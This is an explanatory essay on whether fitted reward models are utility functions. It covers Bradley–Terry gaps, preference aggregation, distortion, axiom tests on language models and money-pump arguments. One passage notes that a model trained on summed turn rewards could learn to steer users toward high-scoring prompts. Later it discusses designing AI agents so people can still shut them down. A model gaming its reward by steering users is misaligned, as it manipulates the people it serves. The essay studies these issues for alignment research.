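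Finally, under an equilibrium, people sometimes get a response they like less. In the 60–70–80 example, one reader in six would get C, which has much of the science wrong. Language models' responses already vary because their words are sampled at random, and variety does little harm when the responses differ only in style. For factual questions, a developer could reject incorrect responses first and compute the equilibrium over the rest.

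When the cycle comes from people with different tastes, a mixture also serves them worse than a reward that depends on who is asking. In the running example, the equilibrium plays each response a third of the time, so Ann, Ben and Cem each get their favourite only that often. Each of them has a transitive ranking, so a reward model that took the reader's identity as an input could give all three their favourite every time without deleting any of their judgments. It would not help Dora, whose criterion changes from one comparison to the next.

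## If a reward fits the comparisons, is it a utility function in the full sense?

If the comparisons contain no cycles and the fitted rewards match every choice probability, the rewards rank the responses correctly. But reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A language model that always writes B averages 1.5, and one that writes A and C half the time each averages 1. If B's reward were 0.5, the ranking would be the same, but the second model would have the higher average.

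Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so choosing between these two language models means choosing between lotteries over responses. A utility function in the full sense must rank lotteries as well as single responses, so that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high.

### Four axioms for lotteries

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have such a function. Here, pX + (1 − p)Z denotes the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

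| Axiom | What it requires of any lotteries X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some mixture is worse |

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function represents them. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

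We can measure these utilities by giving the best response a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other response B is the probability p at which the rater finds B exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity and independence guarantee that exactly one such p exists. Independence also lets us replace B with this lottery inside any larger lottery without making the larger one better or worse, which is why the utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its responses.

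Suppose two raters both prefer response A to B and B to C, so they give the same answer to every comparison between two single responses. Both assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, but one assigns B 0.8 and the other assigns it 0.3. If they had to choose between a language model that always writes B and one that writes A or C with equal probability, the first rater would choose the model that always writes B, and the second would choose the other model.

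Comparisons between single responses can't test independence or continuity. A rater worried about dangerous answers might judge a lottery only by the worst response it could produce. This rater can still rank single responses, with A above B and B above C. But even a tiny chance of C makes a mixture of A and C as bad as C, so no such mixture is better than B, which violates continuity. An even mixture of A and C is also no better than an even mixture of B and C, although A is better than B, which violates independence.

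Ordinary preferences about money can violate independence too. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The last two options are the first two, each with an added one-third chance of getting nothing. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference requires $3 million to have less than twice the utility of $1 million, and the second requires it to have more than twice.

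### What reward gaps measure

Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds that raters choose one response over the other. It measures how reliably they choose that response, not how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of responses. The first pair differs only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. If raters pick the better response 99% of the time in both pairs, both reward gaps are ln 99, or about 4.6.

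*ResponseRank* (2025) takes the more favourable view that the learned differences are meaningful measures of preference strength. This is right if raters' judgments are equally noisy for every pair, because raters then make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger, but not if some differences are easier to see than others, as in Xing's attention model.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, but this comparison favours the first model because it was trained to predict amounts. The raters also never paid anything, so the amounts may differ from what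 they would actually pay.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley–Terry because they don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry implies a logistic distribution only for repeated judgments of one pair, and these amounts are pooled over thousands of different pairs.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

Gaps are even harder to interpret when raters disagree. Suppose 90% of raters find A better than B by 1 unit of utility, and 10% find B better than A by 20 units. Among 100 raters, A's supporters would gain 90 units in total from getting A instead of B, and B's supporters would gain 200 from getting B instead of A, so B has the higher total utility. But if all the raters pick the response they prefer, A wins 90% of comparisons, and its reward is ln 9 (about 2.2) higher than B's.

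Noise in the raters' choices gives the reward model some information about how strong their preferences are. If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 66% of comparisons, and its lead in reward shrinks to 0.65. If the majority's preference were weaker than about 0.22 units, its choices would be so close to random that B would win most comparisons.

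One could object that the total is meaningless, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the unit of anyone's utility. Dividing the minority's utilities by 20 would represent their preferences just as well, but A would then have the higher total. To conclude that B is better, a developer must assume that strengths of preference can be compared between people, and the theorem gives no way to compare them.

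Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make such an assumption by putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A user picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). Here β measures how reliably people choose. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any language model could achieve, divided by the average the method achieves, for the worst possible population. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. With β = 10, a user picks a response whose utility is 0.1 higher about 73% of the time, and in the worst case no method achieves more than about a fifth of the highest possible average.

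Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β if training must keep the model close to the original. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method that recovers the direction of the population's average utility. Its assumptions must exclude the worst cases, since Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can handle them all.

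### Comparing scores across prompts

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves one additive constant free for the whole utility function, but fitted rewards leave one free for each prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these extra constants don't change which language model is best. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt about the sea, for example, raises every model's average reward by the same amount.

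The constants do matter when a developer compares scores between prompts. Suppose two responses about the sea score 3 and 2, two about tax law score 1 and −1, and the developer keeps the top half for further training. The developer would keep both responses about the sea. Adding 5 to both tax scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the developer would then keep both tax responses instead. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this kind of selection. One procedure it examines subtracts an offset from all the scores for a prompt, and on 378 prompts this never changed the order of responses within a prompt. Raters' comparisons within prompts therefore can't determine which offsets are right.

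The constants also matter in long conversations if training adds up the rewards for every turn. A language model's reply affects what the user asks next, so the model could learn to steer users towards prompts whose scores happen to be high.

The relative size of gaps on different prompts matters even in ordinary training, because improving a model on one prompt may make it worse on another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and another makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. If raters prefer the improved response 95% of the time on all three prompts, each improvement adds 2.9 to the reward. The two small improvements together add 5.9, so training favours the model that leaves the medical error in place.

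Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only which response won each comparison can always find the best available model. They also tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start. Some of those increases may be noise, but they are what we would expect if training improves the model on some prompts at the expense of others.

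### Do language models satisfy the axioms?

A developer can test independence and continuity by asking about lotteries. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models this way, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.

| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask each question in both orders; the answer should not change |
| Transitivity | Ask about every pair among three options |
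| Continuity | Offer $20 for certain or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, and raise p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5; the model should switch only once |
| Independence | Mix both options with the same third lottery; the preference should not reverse |

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Models satisfied the axioms slightly less often when prompted to act afraid or angry.

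The tests are weaker evidence for a utility function than their names suggest. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model that calculates average winnings correctly will pass both, so these tests measure arithmetic and instruction-following more than the model's own preferences. The completeness test mainly detects order effects. It can't distinguish options the model finds equally good from options it finds incomparable, which would take something like a sweetening test.

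No finite set of questions can refute continuity, because a preference that seems to violate it might still switch at a probability nobody asked about. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options. A model that switches back and forth as the probability rises is violating transitivity or independence instead. Andrews recommends tests designed for finite data. For example, a developer can ask a model to divide a budget between investments that pay out in different circumstances, and vary their prices. The developer can then check a condition that holds exactly when some set of beliefs and some utility function that values each extra dollar no more than the last could explain the choices.

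It is also unclear whether the answers express preferences. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B generated reasoning that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model can answer one kind of question sensibly and contradict those answers when asked another kind. In a preregistered experiment in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 judged 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as an 80% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $20. In separate calls, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

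If a model chooses the likelier gamble with probability c and prices it higher with probability v, a choice and a pair of prices drawn independently disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

At the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48.4% of cases. In 38.9% of cases, the models chose the gamble more likely to win but priced the other higher, and in 9.5% they did the reverse. Coin flips would disagree 50% of the time, but would produce both kinds of disagreement equally often. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same pattern as the models' in people in the 1970s.

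At the highest reasoning settings, the rate of disagreement between choices and prices fell to 30.7%. Given the overall frequencies of those choices and prices, the lowest possible rate was 27.1%. Disagreement was rare in a separate set of pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when probability and prize didn't conflict.

Suppose a model prices the gamble that is likelier to pay out at $3.50 and the other at $4.50, but chooses the likelier one. If a selling price is the sum that the model ranks equal to the gamble, these answers violate transitivity, because the model ranks the unlikely gamble equal to $4.50, $4.50 above $3.50, $3.50 equal to the likelier gamble, and the likelier gamble above the unlikely one. Another explanation is that the model focuses on probabilities when choosing and on prizes when pricing, so its preference depends on the question.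 In that case, a reward model trained on an AI judge's scores and another trained on the same judge's pairwise choices could rank the options in opposite orders, even though each fits its own data perfectly.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, in which someone with such preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where they started. Gustafsson's example is an academic negotiating with a dean in 1955. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in prestige lowers the salary by only $500. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more.

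1. The academic has an offer of the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship.
2. They pay $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship.
3. They pay $20 to exchange that for the full professorship.

They now have their original offer and are $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

An academic who knows which trades will be offered can avoid being exploited. They would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so they stop after the first trade. This is not exploitation, because they paid for something they prefer to what they had.

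Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the order of the offers. The academic again starts with the full professorship and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, but will stop as soon as the academic accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

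The academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so they would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and they would take the associate one. This makes the first offer a choice between the associate professorship and the full one minus $20. If they prefer the full professorship to the associate one by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, the price can exceed $1 million.

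Gustafsson argues that resolving to refuse every offer doesn't help the academic, because a rational choice depends only on what the person can still get. If the academic reaches the third offer, refusing means keeping a job they like less than the one on offer. Refusing to pay even a cent doesn't help either, because someone who strictly prefers one option to another should be willing to give up at least a little to get it.

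Such deans may be rare, but Gustafsson replies that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, and that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Language models may face a more practical risk. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that money pumps can directly exploit language models' intransitive preferences.

### Can incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

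The case against incomplete preferences is more disputed. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar comes with the egg. An owner of the egg might trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus $1. Neither trade goes against their preferences, yet they have lost a dollar. But nothing forces them to accept both trades, so this isn't a reliable way to exploit them.

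Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of four offers in which, he argues, a rational person would be forced to lose. An owner who refuses all four keeps the egg.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner can't compare the egg with the album minus $1, so they might accept the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks ending up with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything better than the album, so a cautious owner accepts the third. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, which they also can't compare, so they might pay the $2. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 and can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus $1, so the cautious owner accepts it and pays $1 for an egg they already had.

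Thornley replies that the owner can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After refusing to pay $1 for the egg, they will not pay $2 for it, and after refusing the album, they will not take the album minus $1. They can therefore refuse all four offers safely. Thornley proves that if strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming, this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference.

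The policy doesn't rescue cyclic preferences in the same way. An academic who refuses to pay the $20 must also refuse the associate professorship, which they like less than the full professorship minus $20. They must then refuse the assistant professorship, which they like less than the associate one. They keep the full professorship for free, but only by turning down the assistant professorship, which they prefer.

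Gustafsson would object that the owner's policy gives weight to options that are no longer available, which is much like honoring a sunk cost. This is a real disagreement about rational choice, but Thornley's main question is whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. A system could follow the policy, and would gain by doing so, whether or not philosophers approve of it.

Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences never ends up with a sure loss, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, if it compares whole plans and excludes any plan worse than one that was available earlier.

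A remaining worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this confuses what the agent chose with what it had to choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have walked towards the water. Petersen also proves a limit on how far agents' preferences can become complete in practice when they meet options they had never considered. *Why Not Subagents?* presents an argument for the opposite conclusion, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete them.

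### Must a reward be a utility function?

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and gives a slightly weaker argument for continuity. On this view, a rater whose judgments violate these axioms is making a mistake, and a reward that represents the corrected preferences should be a utility function in the full sense. To find that reward, developers would have to ask raters about lotteries or strength of preference as well as comparisons between single responses.

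The argument applies to the preferences of one agent, so the cycle in Ann, Ben and Cem's pooled votes doesn't make any of them irrational. But an AI system that traded according to their majority preferences would be vulnerable to the dean's offers.

Thornley and Petersen's arguments support a weaker requirement, Suzumura consistency, which rules out preference cycles, including those that contain some ties. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they lose their force if incomplete preferences are acceptable, but his arguments against these cycles don't assume it. A developer could still train on a utility function that agrees with all the raters' preferences, but that function would also rank responses the raters had left unranked.

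Thornley's *The shutdown problem* proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that the agents are useful and people can still shut them down. Requiring every reward to define a complete ranking would rule out that design.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the goal that both sides start from. It challenges the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible. Andrews wants to train models to satisfy axioms of this kind, but warns that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour. A reward that always ranked the most dangerous answer highest could satisfy all four axioms.
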